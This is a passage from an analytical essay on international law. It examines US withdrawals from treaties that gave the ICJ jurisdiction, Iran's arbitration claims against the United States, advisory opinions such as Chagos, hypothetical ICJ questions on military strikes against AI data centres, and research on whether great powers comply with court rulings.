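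The second withdrawal came from a dispute over Jerusalem. In May 2018 the United States moved its embassy there from Tel Aviv, and on 28 September Palestine sued it under the diplomatic protocol, arguing that an embassy must stand on the host state's own territory. The United States does not recognise Palestine as a state and had already told the UN that the two had no treaty relations under the convention. John Bolton, the national security adviser, announced the withdrawal from the protocol on 3 October, the day of the order in Iran's case. He also promised to review every other agreement that might expose the United States to the court's jurisdiction. Palestine's case remained pending, but in 2021 Palestine asked the judges to postpone the hearing to allow talks.

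| What the United States left | What came before | Notice | Effect on existing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consular protocol, March 2005 | Final judgment for Mexico | None | The judgment still bound it |
| Diplomatic protocol, October 2018 | Palestine's application | None | The case stayed on the list |
| Treaty of Amity, October 2018 | Emergency order for Iran | One year | Both cases continued, with weaker remedies |

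The United States did the same in the Nicaragua case, ending its optional clause declaration after it lost on jurisdiction. In each dispute it withdrew the consent to jurisdiction that the other side had relied on, but no withdrawal ended a case already under way. In 2008, three years after the United States left the consular protocol, Mexico returned to the court to request an interpretation of the earlier judgment, which Article 60 of the ICJ Statute allows without new consent.

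The United States does not always leave a treaty when another state sues under it. It stayed in the Treaty of Amity for fifteen years after the judges rejected its self-defence argument in *Oil Platforms*, and for more than two years after Iran sued over its frozen assets. It also stayed in the consular protocol after losing *LaGrand*. It seems to leave when it expects further suits or when a case threatens a policy the president cares about, though four episodes are too few to prove a rule.

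Because the compromissory clause was part of the Treaty of Amity, the United States also had to give up the treaty's commercial and consular provisions. If militants seized an American embassy today, the government could no longer bring a case under any of the three instruments that gave the court jurisdiction in 1980, because it has withdrawn from all of them.

### Case A/34 at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

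On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026 it began a much larger war alongside Israel, hitting more than 13,000 targets in 39 days, according to Aceris Law's *Could Iran Bring the U.S. to Arbitration Over Its Iran Strikes?* (2026). With the Treaty of Amity gone, Iran had no obvious way to bring these attacks before the ICJ, so it turned to a court that the two countries had set up to end the hostage crisis.

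The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal sits in The Hague and has nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six choose the other three. The tribunal was created by the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981, under which Iran freed the hostages and the United States released Iranian assets. It has finished its work on private claims but still hears disputes between the two governments. It labels cases about the meaning or performance of the accords themselves with the letter A.

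Iran filed Case A/34 in February or March 2026, according to VOI's *Iran Files Lawsuit Against the US to Arbitrate Court*, which cites the news agency of Iran's judiciary. The filing became public only on 12 May, when Iran International's *Iran files case against US at Hague arbitration court* (2026) relayed another Iranian report. The claim covers the attacks of June 2025, economic sanctions and threats of force. Iran wants the tribunal to order the United States to stop interfering in Iranian affairs and pay full compensation. Majid Ansari, Iran's vice-president for legal affairs, said in November that a second complaint, about the 2026 war, was in the last stage of registration (Anadolu Agency's *İran, ABD ve 4 Avrupa ülkesinde, savaş suçları iddiasıyla hukuki süreç başlattı*).

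Paragraph 17 of the General Declaration, the main text of the accords, lets either government submit a dispute over "any provision" to binding arbitration, with no time limit. Some reports suggested that Iran was decades too late, but the January 1982 deadline for reaching the tribunal applied to private claims, not to disputes about the accords. The United States ended the Treaty of Amity by giving notice, but it could not end its consent to this arbitration the same way, because the accords contain no withdrawal clause.

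Iran relies on paragraph 1, in which the United States promised that its policy "is and from now on will be" not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, directly or indirectly, politically or militarily.

### The likely American defence

The United States has already answered a claim under the same paragraph, Case A/30, which Iran brought in 1996 over American sanctions and alleged covert operations. The American reply is the best guide to what the United States will argue now. Doughty Street Chambers sets out the reply's main points.

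The first is that paragraph 1 creates no legal duty. American lawyers described it as a general political commitment because it uses the word "policy" and sets no standard by which a tribunal could judge national security decisions. Aceris Law replies that the right to arbitrate disputes over any provision suggests that this one has legal effect. It adds that American courts have treated the accords as binding. But a tribunal may have the power to interpret every paragraph and still conclude that one of them is a statement of policy. The words "from now on" are a stronger argument for Iran, since they look like a promise about the future and would be odd in a description of existing policy.

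The second point is that the pledge protects only Iran's *internal* affairs, whereas the United States was responding to an external threat. This fits the June 2025 strikes fairly well, because their declared purpose was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Andreas Zimmermann, a German professor of international law quoted by Aceris Law, argues that even such an attack interferes with a country's own choices about energy and defence. But on that view almost any attack on a country would count as intervention in its internal affairs, so the word "internal" would add very little.

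The 2026 war looks harder to defend. It killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump told Iranians to "take over your government". That looks much like the coercion over a country's political system that the ICJ condemned in the Nicaragua case. Iran's second complaint may be much stronger than Case A/34 if the tribunal accepts that the pledge is binding. It should also be easier to prove than Case A/30, where Iran had to show what American agents had done in secret.

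The third American argument is that Iran may not profit from its own wrongs. The ICJ did not need to decide a similar argument in *Oil Platforms*, and rejected it in 2023 because Iran's alleged misconduct was not sufficiently connected to its claims. The connection could be closer this time, because the United States would say that its strikes responded to Iranian conduct. It could also cite Iran's attacks during the war, including those on data centres in the Gulf. Even so, an applicant's misconduct might be a better reason to reduce its compensation than to reject its whole claim.

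The tribunal is unlikely to rule on any of these arguments soon. It takes the cases between the two governments in order, and Case A/30 is still pending after thirty years, so Doughty Street Chambers does not expect the tribunal to reach Case A/34 for some time. A request for interim measures could also take years. If Iran won, courts in other countries could in principle enforce the award, but they would have to order the seizure of American property.

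A settlement is more plausible and has a precedent. In January 2016, as the nuclear agreement took effect, the United States agreed to pay Iran $1.7 billion to settle a claim at the tribunal that was about 35 years old. The claim was over weapons that the Shah's government had paid for and never received.

### The killing of Soleimani and other claims

One narrow route to the ICJ may remain over the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani by an American drone in Baghdad on 3 January 2020. Both countries are parties, without reservations, to a 1973 convention that requires states to prevent and punish crimes against diplomats and other protected persons. The United States cited the convention against Iran in the hostages case, but the judges had other grounds for jurisdiction and did not rule on this one.

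Under Article 13 of the convention, Iran must first try to negotiate and then ask for arbitration. Iran may go to the ICJ if the two sides cannot organise the arbitration within six months. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Threat of ICJ Claim Based on Soleimani Assassination*, Iran announced in January 2024 that it had twice invited the United States to negotiate, starting in September 2023. Iran had not sued by the summer of 2025, perhaps to avoid disrupting nuclear talks.

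The claim depends on why Soleimani was in Iraq. Iraq's prime minister at the time said Soleimani was bringing a reply to a Saudi message, which could make him a protected envoy. The United States denied this. Iran would also have to persuade the judges that third countries, as well as the host, must respect an envoy's protection, that the law of armed conflict does not displace that protection, and that the United States knew about his mission. If Iran won, the ruling would cover only this killing and not the wars of 2025 and 2026.

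Iran has also used its own courts. Hassan Abdolianpour, a senior official in the judiciary, said in November 2026 that they had awarded more than $290 billion against the United States, and that Iran had already enforced some of the judgments (Press TV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026)). He also mentioned seized American assets and vessels, and claims against Jordan and several Gulf states (Israel National News' *Iran says it is suing US, Jordan, and Gulf states* (2026)). Iran had complained to the ICJ in 2016 that American courts were doing much the same to its own property. Few foreign courts are likely to enforce the Iranian judgments, so Iran would mostly have to collect by seizing assets itself.

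The largest sum Iran has come near obtaining was in a political deal. A June 2026 memorandum between the two governments mentioned at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction, according to CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US* (2026). It also covered the release of frozen Iranian funds and an end to military operations, but fighting resumed on 7 July, less than three weeks after the two sides agreed to the memorandum, Just Security reports.

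## Advisory opinions as a way around consent

After the Treaty of Amity ended, Iran had almost no way to sue the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The UN General Assembly, however, can ask the court whether a state is breaking the law without a treaty or that state's consent. The court answers with an advisory opinion, which is not binding. Britain rejected one such opinion on its claim to the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, but six years later it signed a treaty giving up sovereignty over them.

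### Who may ask, and why no veto applies

Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the ICJ for an opinion on "any legal question". The Assembly can authorise other UN organs and specialised agencies to request opinions, but only on questions arising within the scope of their activities. A single state cannot request one, so a government that wants an opinion has to win a majority in one of these bodies.

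A permanent member of the Security Council could try to veto a request for an advisory opinion there. The Council has made only one request, in 1970, about South Africa's presence in Namibia. In the General Assembly, each member has one vote and none has a veto. Abstentions do not count. Opponents can argue that a request is an "important question" needing two-thirds of the votes, but the 1994 request on nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43, just under two-thirds.

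A veto in the Security Council can lead the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion. In October 2003 the United States vetoed a draft resolution against the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank, and in December the Assembly asked the ICJ about its legal consequences. Article 12 of the UN Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute that the Council is dealing with, but the judges held that asking for an opinion is not a recommendation.

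The International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023) explains that once a request arrives, the registrar notifies every state entitled to appear before the court. Governments may then send written statements, comment on one another's and speak at hearings. In the Chagos proceedings, 31 states and the African Union filed statements. Because there is no respondent, a government that does not take part loses only the chance to be heard.

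### The consent objection

The classic precedent for refusing an opinion dates from 1923. The Council of the League of Nations asked the ICJ's predecessor whether Russia owed Finland a duty to give autonomy to Eastern Carelia, a Russian region on the Finnish border. Finland said Russia had promised this when the two countries made peace in 1920. Soviet Russia, which was not a League member, telegraphed that Carelia was an internal matter and that it would take no part in the proceedings.

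The judges declined to answer, by seven votes to four. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) wrote that no state can be compelled to submit its disputes to any kind of settlement without its consent, and that answering would be "substantially equivalent to deciding the dispute". The judges also doubted that, without Russia's evidence, they could find out what the two countries had agreed.

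Burton's *Searching for the Eastern Carelia Principle* shows that the ICJ has repeatedly endorsed this principle but never applied it. In 1950 the judges held that they had the power to give an opinion without the consent of the states in dispute, because the opinion goes to the UN organ that requested it rather than to those states. A lack of consent could still be a reason to decline a request, so later objectors have argued that the court should use its discretion to do so.

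Spain objected in the 1975 Western Sahara case that it had not consented to the court's ruling on the territory's historical status, according to the ICJ's summary. Western Sahara was then a Spanish colony, and the UN General Assembly had asked for the court's opinion. The judges answered that the Assembly wanted help with its own work on decolonisation and was not trying to settle Morocco's dispute with Spain, and that their answer would not affect Spain's existing rights. Israel raised the same objection over the West Bank barrier. In July 2004 the court replied that the question belonged to "a much broader frame of reference than a bilateral dispute", given the UN's responsibility for peace and its long involvement with Palestine.

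The Chagos opinion took these replies further. The islands had been part of the British colony of Mauritius until 1965, when Britain detached them for an American base on the largest, Diego Garcia. Mauritius became independent three years later. It could not sue Britain over the detachment, because Britain's optional clause declaration excludes disputes with Commonwealth members, and in 2015 an UNCLOS tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction over sovereignty. Two years later Mauritius persuaded the Assembly to ask the Court whether its decolonisation had been lawfully completed.

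Britain and the United States called the Chagos request a bilateral dispute in disguise, and their objection had some merit. In Western Sahara the court had stressed that existing territorial rights were not at stake, and in the barrier case the Assembly had dealt with the subject for decades. Neither was true of Chagos, which the Assembly had largely ignored for about forty years. The court still agreed, by twelve votes to two, to answer. According to the International Court of Justice's *Separation of the Chagos (Advisory Opinion)* (2019), the Assembly had not asked it to resolve a territorial dispute, and an opinion on a legal issue does not become a ruling between two states because they disagree about that issue.

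Joan Donoghue, once a junior member of the American team in the Nicaragua case, and Peter Tomka of Slovakia were the two judges who voted to decline the Chagos request. *Placing Sovereignty*, an article on Donoghue's dissent, explains that she distinguished the case from Western Sahara because the request centred on who owned the islands and Britain had persistently refused to litigate that. Even Kirill Gevorgian, who voted with the majority, thought the request "sits on the borderline" between advising the Assembly and settling a dispute (Gevorgian (2019), in *Separation of the Chagos (Decl. Gevorgian)*).

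### What would be a compelling reason to refuse

Under Article 65 of the ICJ Statute, the court "may" give an advisory opinion, so the judges are free to decline. But they say that only "compelling reasons" would justify a refusal, because answering is part of their work for the UN. They recognise two such reasons in principle. One is that answering would circumvent the rule that a state's disputes cannot be submitted to judges without its consent. The other is that they lack enough information to settle the facts on which the answer depends.

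The judges have also rejected other reasons for declining to give an opinion. In the Chagos proceedings, some states argued that an opinion would not help the General Assembly, but the court leaves the Assembly to decide what it needs. Others argued that the 2015 arbitration had already settled the matter, and the judges replied that the arbitrators had decided different issues.

No request to the ICJ has yet met the test for refusal. An objecting state would probably have to show that the Assembly had no purpose of its own and was merely passing on one government's claim, or that a government held the essential facts and was unwilling to disclose them. Both arguments are stronger for a single secret military strike than they were for a colonial boundary recorded in British archives.

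### Nuclear Weapons: asking about a whole class of force

On 8 July 1996 the court answered one request about nuclear weapons and refused another, in which the World Health Organization had asked whether using such weapons would break international law. The International Court of Justice (1996) found too little connection between that question and the agency's functions. The WHO deals with the effects of weapons on health, and those effects are the same whether or not the use is lawful. The court therefore lacked jurisdiction, and this remains the only request the ICJ has refused. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications networks, would probably meet the same obstacle if it asked about the bombing of data centres.

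The Assembly's own request was admissible. It asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was permitted "in any circumstance". Nuclear states objected that the question was abstract and hypothetical, but the judges held that they could advise on a general legal question without knowing of any particular attack.

The judges agreed that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses, and that any use of nuclear weapons must also respect the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians. By eleven votes to three, they found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaties or custom. They split seven to seven on the central paragraph, which passed on President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote. In it, the court said that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but that it could not conclude definitively whether this held in an extreme case of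 self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

Three of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph thought it too permissive, because they considered any use of nuclear weapons illegal, so the tie did not mean that half the court thought the weapons lawful. Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, voted against it partly because she thought the court should not have left the main question unanswered. The judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue nuclear disarmament talks in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands later relied on that duty in its suit against Britain.

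Judges asked for an opinion on a type of attack could easily agree on general rules and then divide over the case that governments care about most, as they did in the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Both sides have quoted that opinion ever since, and no nuclear state gave up its weapons because of it.

### Chagos: from an opinion to an unratified treaty

On 25 February 2019 the judges advised, by thirteen votes to one, that the decolonisation of Mauritius had not been lawfully completed and that Britain must end its administration of the islands "as rapidly as possible". They gave little weight to Mauritian ministers' consent in 1965, because Mauritius was then under British authority. In May the Assembly voted 116 to six to give Britain six months to leave.

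Britain appeared in The Hague and argued its case, but after the opinion it stayed in the Chagos Archipelago, saying that the opinion was only advisory and that it had no doubt about its sovereignty. If the judges were right, Britain was continuing to break the law of decolonisation. Monaghan's *Reflections on the UK's Assertion of Sovereignty over the Chagos Archipelago* calls the British claim tenuous.

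Another court gave the opinion more force. Mauritius had asked for a sea boundary with the Maldives, its neighbour if it owns the islands. The Maldives objected that drawing one would require deciding Britain's claim to the islands in Britain's absence. In January 2021 a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected the objection. It accepted that the opinion was not binding but held that the ICJ's findings still had legal effect, that Mauritian sovereignty could be inferred from them, and that Britain's continued claim was a "mere assertion". The chamber drew the boundary in April 2023.

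This ruling bound only Mauritius and the Maldives, but it makes the ICJ's answer to the consent objection look weaker than it did in 2019. The ICJ's judges had said they were not settling a territorial dispute, and within two years other judges had used their opinion to treat that dispute as settled.

In November 2022 Britain's Conservative government agreed to negotiate. Its announcement mentioned "relevant legal proceedings". Policy Exchange, a London think tank critical of the talks, takes this to mean the opinion and the 2021 ruling. Keir Starmer's Labour government later defended the deal by saying that further cases could lead to binding judgments that would threaten the base. These explanations are fairly good evidence that the litigation mattered, although a government making an unpopular concession also has a motive to blame the courts.

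Under the treaty of 22 May 2025, Britain recognises Mauritian sovereignty over all the Chagos Islands and keeps Diego Garcia for an initial 99 years, paying at least £120 million a year, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). The United States initially welcomed the treaty, but in January 2026, during a quarrel with Europe over Greenland, President Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) adds a second cause for the reversal, Britain's refusal to let the United States use the base for offensive operations against Iran.

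Britain needs legislation before it can ratify the treaty. The House of Commons passed a bill in October 2025 and the House of Lords passed an amended version in January. On 13 April 2026 the government dropped it because Britain and the United States had not agreed on an updated exchange of notes about the base, and by 11 November it had not brought the bill back (Le Mauricien's *Chagos : échéance initiale confirmée au mois prochain*). Defence Secretary Wes Streeting said in September that Britain could not go ahead without American support.

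Andy Burnham, now prime minister, has promised Mauritius a joint roadmap by the end of December 2026, according to Le Mauricien's *Chagos : un ultimatum diplomatique avant fin décembre*. Navin Ramgoolam, his Mauritian counterpart, says he will consider legal action if it is not ready by then. allAfrica's *L'île réclame des actes et se prépare à une bataille juridique* (2026) reports that he also argues Britain's signature already creates duties, citing the rule that a state must not defeat the purpose of a treaty it has signed. Mauritius still cannot sue Britain under the optional clause. A new UNCLOS tribunal might be more willing than the 2015 one to start from Mauritian sovereignty, now that the special chamber has done so.

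The opinion therefore helped to change British policy but has not yet changed who runs the islands. The remaining obstacle is the United States, an ally that was never a party to the treaty, though the treaty was meant to protect its base. In the Mauritian commentary *Quand le droit se heurte à la puissance* (allAfrica, 2026), Nad Sivaramen asks what a legal victory is worth without political and strategic means. This victory helped produce a signed treaty six years later, on terms that let the base stay.

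### The Palestinian territory and climate opinions

Since Chagos the Assembly has asked the court for three more opinions. On 19 July 2024 the court advised that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful, that Israel must end it as rapidly as possible, and that other states must not recognise the situation as legal or help to maintain it. On 23 July 2025 it advised unanimously that states have duties under treaties and customary law to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and that a state that breaches those duties may owe reparation. The third opinion, given in October 2025, concerned Israel's duties towards the UN and its aid work in the occupied Palestinian territory.

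| Opinion | Assembly vote to ask | Judges' vote on the main finding | Later Assembly vote in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1996 | 78–43 | 7–7, casting vote | 115–22 |
| West Bank barrier, 2004 | 90–8 | 14–1 | 150–6 |
| Chagos, 2019 | 94–15 | 13–1 | 116–6 |
| Occupied Palestinian territory, 2024 | 87–26 | 11–4 | 124–14 |
| Climate change, 2025 | No vote (consensus) | Unanimous | 141–8 |

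None of the four contested requests in the table won the votes of half the UN's members. They passed because so many governments abstained. Support grew after each opinion, probably because governments find it easier to vote for what the court has already said than to bring a friendly government before it.

Support in the Assembly has been a poor predictor of compliance. In September 2024 the Assembly gave Israel twelve months to withdraw, but Israel did not withdraw by the deadline. Israel regards the territory as vital to its security and has American backing, whereas Britain could accept Mauritian sovereignty and keep the use of the base. The opinion has had more effect on third countries. In 2025 Slovenia and Spain banned imports from Israeli settlements, which fits the court's advice on trade, although the war in Gaza had also turned public opinion in both countries against Israel.

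The climate opinion is not addressed to any one government, so none can end the matter by complying or be solely to blame for refusing. According to the Centre for International Law, the resolution of 20 May 2026, which Vanuatu prepared, is meant to strengthen the opinion's influence on climate negotiations and lawsuits. This influence is slower, and a single powerful government would find it hard to block.

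### Two questions about attacks on AI facilities

A group of states worried about attacks on data centres could ask the Assembly to send the court a general question:

> In what circumstances, if any, does international law permit a state to use force against a data centre in another state in order to stop the training or operation of an AI system?

Such a question would almost certainly be admissible. It is at least as concrete as the nuclear question and names no state. The Assembly could also show its own interest, since it has a Charter role in peace and security and adopted its first resolution on military uses of AI in December 2024.

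The judges would need little evidence to restate the rules on the use of force and on attacks against civilian buildings. They would need much more to say when, if ever, an AI system is dangerous enough to justify an attack, and experts disagree about that. The court would probably issue an opinion like its 1996 one on nuclear weapons, which stated general rules firmly but left the hardest case undecided. An attacker would then argue that its strike fell within that undecided case because the AI system it bombed threatened its survival.

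The nuclear request is the best guide to how the vote might go. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all voted against it and lost. Governments that want to keep the option of a strike would oppose this request too, but some might abstain, because the countries with the most data centres would gain from a clear rule protecting data centres. Eighty or ninety votes in favour could be enough.

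After an attack, the host state might prefer a question about the incident:

> What are the legal consequences, for the states concerned and for all other states, of the attack of [date] on the data centre at [place]?

The consent objection would be strongest here, because the question concerns one event between two governments, without decades of UN work behind it, and an answer would come very close to deciding their dispute. The host state's best reply would be that the attack endangers international peace and that the question also concerns the duties of all other states. Given the court's record since 1950, a majority would probably accept this reply, but more judges might side with Donoghue and Tomka than in 2019.

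Evidence is the greater difficulty. In the Chagos proceedings the judges had Britain's official records. After a strike they would need to know who carried it out, what the computers were doing and what the attacker believed. Much of that would be in intelligence files or company logs, which the court cannot force anyone to hand over. The Assembly could first appoint a fact-finding commission and send its report with the request, but the report would help establish the physical damage more than the attacker's reasons.

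Votes on this question would depend on who the attacker was. Many governments might abstain on a request about an American or Chinese strike, as they did when the General Assembly called on the United States to comply with the Nicaragua judgment. A request about Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf would divide governments differently, and the United States might hesitate to support it because the answer could also apply to its own bombing of Iran.

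Neither question would bring quick relief. The court took seven months to give its opinion on the West Bank barrier, even though it hurried, and twenty months on Chagos. It has never issued an emergency order in advisory proceedings. If the Assembly could ask only one question, the best choice would be a general one that precisely describes the type of attack, for instance a strike outside any existing war on a data centre that no armed force uses. The judges could answer without deciding the facts of any particular attack, and the host state could then try to show that its own case fitted the description. If it found another court with jurisdiction, it could cite the opinion there, as Mauritius did against the Maldives.

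## Does defiance show that rulings do not constrain great powers?

After the Chagos opinion Britain agreed to give up sovereignty over the islands, but on terms that let it keep the base. The United States, China and Russia conceded less in their own disputes. A sceptic can build a short argument on this record:

1. Great powers disobey courts when their vital interests are at stake.
2. Nobody can enforce a ruling against them.
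3. Striking a rival's AI programme, or protecting one's own, is a vital interest.
4. So a court would not restrain a great power in a dispute over such a strike.

The best-known argument for the first premise is *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers* (2016), an essay by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison that appeared the day before the South China Sea award. Allison argued that China would be following precedent if it ignored the ruling, because no permanent member of the UN Security Council had ever accepted a decision by such a court that "in their view" harmed their sovereignty or security. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* quotes this claim and disputes it. Opinio Juris' *Why China Will Ignore the UNCLOS Tribunal Judgment* (2015) had already predicted that China would ignore the tribunal and probably get away with it.

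The American law professors Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, argue that states are more likely to ignore independent tribunals than dependent ones. They call a tribunal dependent when the governments in a dispute appoint the judges for that dispute, and independent when the judges have fixed terms and the court has compulsory jurisdiction. Dependent judges want governments to use them again, so they look for a result that both sides can accept. Independent judges lack this incentive and may rule against a state's interests, and the state is then likely to ignore the ruling.

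Posner and Yoo are less dismissive of courts than Allison. They think tribunals can help when two states disagree about a boundary but would both accept any of several lines rather than fight. But a government that had just bombed a rival's data centre would rarely be in that position.

### Testing the first premise

The words "in their view" make Allison's claim hard to disprove. Whenever a great power obeys a ruling, a sceptic can reply that it did not consider the interest vital. A fair test requires deciding in advance what counts as vital, and territory is an obvious candidate.

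The claim is too strong for territorial disputes. In 1953 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) awarded the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of islets in the English Channel, to Britain, and France accepted the loss. Britain had accepted its own loss in a 1951 case over rich fishing grounds off Norway. The United States accepted the Gulf of Maine boundary, although it had wanted more of the fishing grounds. The stakes were modest in all three cases, and in the Minquiers and Gulf of Maine cases the two governments had chosen to go to court together.

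Two of Allison's examples also look weaker now. He cited Russia's refusal to cooperate over the *Arctic Sunrise*, but Russia later paid about half of what the arbitrators had awarded. He also cited Britain's disregard for a 2015 arbitration over the Chagos Islands, but Britain has since signed its treaty with Mauritius. A 2016 reply to Allison on the Philippine news site Rappler had argued that major powers sometimes reject a verdict and end up complying anyway, as Russia later did in part.

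The evidence does support a narrower version of the premise, which is the version that matters for an attack on an AI facility. No permanent member of the UN Security Council has ended a war or given up the use of a military base because a court ruled against it. The evidence is consistent, but it comes from only a handful of disputes.

### What the compliance studies found

Most research on compliance covers all states, not just the great powers. Constanze Schulte, whose 2004 book found poor compliance with emergency orders, also reviewed the ICJ's final judgments case by case from the 1940s onwards and found that states had carried out most of them, sometimes late, and that lasting open refusal was rare. The usual examples of refusal are Albania, which would not pay Britain for warships damaged by mines in the Corfu Channel; Iceland, which ignored a 1974 judgment on fishing rights; Iran,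 in the hostages case; and the United States, in the case brought by Nicaragua. All four had stayed away from at least part of the proceedings, and only the United States was a great power.

Iceland's case complicates the sceptic's argument because it shows that great powers are not the only states that can defy a court and succeed. Iceland defied a judgment in favour of Britain, a nuclear power with a far larger navy, and in 1975 claimed an even wider fishing zone. Britain gave in the next year, partly because Iceland had threatened to close a NATO base and partly because the law of the sea was moving towards 200-mile zones.

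Three shorter studies reached broadly similar results by different methods. Colter Paulson (2004) examined fourteen final judgments given since 1987, counting a state as compliant if it accepted the judgment as final and made a reasonable good-faith effort to carry it out. He found serious problems in about a third of the cases but no open defiance like that of the United States in 1986. Aloysius Llamzon (2007) also studied judgments given after the Nicaragua case and found that almost all met a looser test, substantial compliance, which allows for delay and gaps. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams (2004) looked at the ICJ's whole history and put compliance at roughly two-thirds.

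These figures measure how often states comply once a case has reached judgment, which differs from how often courts restrain states. Suppose ten disputes arise, and in five of them the respondent would disobey a ruling, so it refuses to let the court hear the case. The court decides the other five, and all five losing states comply. The compliance rate is then 100 per cent, although the court had no influence on half of the disputes. Four of the five permanent members have no optional clause declaration, so this selection probably inflates the compliance rate most for great powers.

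Selection can also make courts look weaker than they are. Suppose instead that an applicant files ten cases and seven settle on terms close to what the law requires, as Iran and the United States settled the case over Iran Air Flight 655. The three hardest disputes reach judgment, and one loser complies. The compliance rate is 33 per cent, although the law shaped the result in eight of the ten cases. Studies also cannot count the attacks that governments decided against after their lawyers objected. Nobody knows which of the two effects is larger, so a compliance rate of two-thirds is not strong evidence for either the sceptics or their opponents.

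A single case of "partial compliance" can also include opposite outcomes. In the case of the Mexican prisoners, Oklahoma spared one man while Texas executed another, so a researcher who gives the United States one score for the case has to average the two outcomes.

The score can also depend on when the researcher writes. In 2002 the ICJ awarded the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, and Nigeria at first rejected the decision. Nigerian troops withdrew in 2006, after UN mediation, and Nigeria completed the handover in 2008. Paulson and Schulte both published in 2004, when Nigeria had not yet complied. Albania agreed to pay Britain in 1992, 43 years after the ICJ's judgment.

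### Are dependent judges better?

Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter, two American scholars of international courts, answered Posner and Yoo in the same law journal in 2005. They objected to the data, especially to using compliance rates and caseloads to measure a court's success. They also asked why governments keep creating independent courts if those courts work so badly.

Helfer and Slaughter argue that a court's independence makes a government's promise more believable. A government that accepts a court it does not control shows its partners that it means to keep its word. It then limits the risk in other ways, for instance by choosing who can be a judge, narrowing the court's jurisdiction or criticising decisions it dislikes. They call the result constrained independence.

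On this view, states accept courts partly because they can make reservations and leave. The American treaty with Iran fits this well, since the United States accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1955, used it in 1979, and could leave with a year's notice. But the permanent members have now made so many exceptions that the theory, though it explains their conduct, gives little reassurance to anyone who wants to sue them.

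Posner and Yoo's favourite examples also have problems. They count the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal as a successful dependent tribunal, but it paid thousands of American claimants largely because the Algiers Accords had set aside Iranian money for that purpose, so payment did not rely on Iran's goodwill. It has left Iran's claim about intervention undecided for thirty years. Their distinction also fits the South China Sea arbitration badly. The arbitrators sat for a single dispute, as dependent ones do, but China had appointed none of them and had no influence over them.

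Posner and Yoo note that states are more willing to comply with a decision when it reflects their interests at the time they submit the dispute. After a strike, a court's jurisdiction would almost certainly rest on consent that the attacker had given years earlier, for other reasons, and would now like to withdraw.

### Enforcement without the Security Council

The second premise is correct about the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any enforcement measure against itself, but the claim that nobody can enforce anything goes too far. Posner and Yoo themselves mention that President Bush ended American tariffs on imported steel in late 2003, after appeal judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) had ruled against them. WTO rules let the winner of a case impose retaliatory tariffs, and the European Union had a list of American goods ready to target.

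Compliance in the steel case depended on a rule that authorised retaliation and a winner whose market mattered to the United States. The interest at stake was also not vital. The United States later blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019. So a great power may obey an effective court for a while and then disable it.

Private investors can also turn to national courts, which in most countries will enforce commercial and investment awards against a state's commercial property. Stephen Schwebel, who had dissented in the Nicaragua case, later sat on the tribunal that ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of the oil company Yukos, according to a Centre for International Law note on his death in April 2026. Russia refused to pay, and the shareholders have spent more than a decade pursuing its assets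 abroad. This costs Russia lawyers' fees and makes it harder for it to keep state property in some countries.

Neither method would stop a military operation. The second premise therefore holds for an order to cease fire and is weaker for a debt.

### Is an AI programme a vital interest?

How far a ruling would constrain an attacker depends largely on what the attacker is trying to achieve. A government that believes a rival's AI system will threaten its survival within weeks will not wait for judges, and a ruling would be unlikely to stop it. In 1996 the ICJ left open whether even using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. But a government might also bomb a data centre for reasons that are important, though not always vital, such as slowing a competitor down, punishing an enemy's ally or adding pressure during a war that has other causes.

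A state with a vital aim may not need any particular method to achieve it. The United States stopped mining Nicaragua's harbours in 1984 but kept supporting the contras. A state that wants to hold back a rival's AI programme can use export controls, sabotage or negotiation instead of a strike. If two methods are likely to work about equally well, the risk of an adverse ruling is one more reason, though perhaps a fairly small one, to avoid the method a court can more easily condemn.

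An attacker's interests also change after a strike. The strike has by then either achieved its aim or failed, and a judgment years later will mostly concern money and responsibility. Paying for a destroyed building does not threaten a great power's survival. It may still resist admitting that it broke the law, which would explain why the United States paid compensation for shooting down Iran Air 655 without accepting legal liability.

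The third premise also treats attacker and defender alike, although normally only the attacker would have reason to fear a court. The host state would be the one seeking a ruling, and its vital interest in its own AI programme gives it a motive to sue, unless it has attacked someone else's facilities and expects to be held to the same rules.

### What a defied ruling can still do

The sceptic's conclusion needs one more assumption, that a ruling matters only if the loser obeys it. Three cases suggest otherwise.

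A ruling can serve as a focal point, an answer people choose because each expects the others to choose it too. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road both do better if they agree on which side to pass, and a sign can settle this even when no police are watching. Ginsburg and McAdams apply this idea to courts. A judgment on a boundary, for example, can show both neighbours and everyone else where to expect each side to stop. An essay in the Progressive Post, the magazine of a European think tank, similarly calls international law one of the system's "clarity devices".

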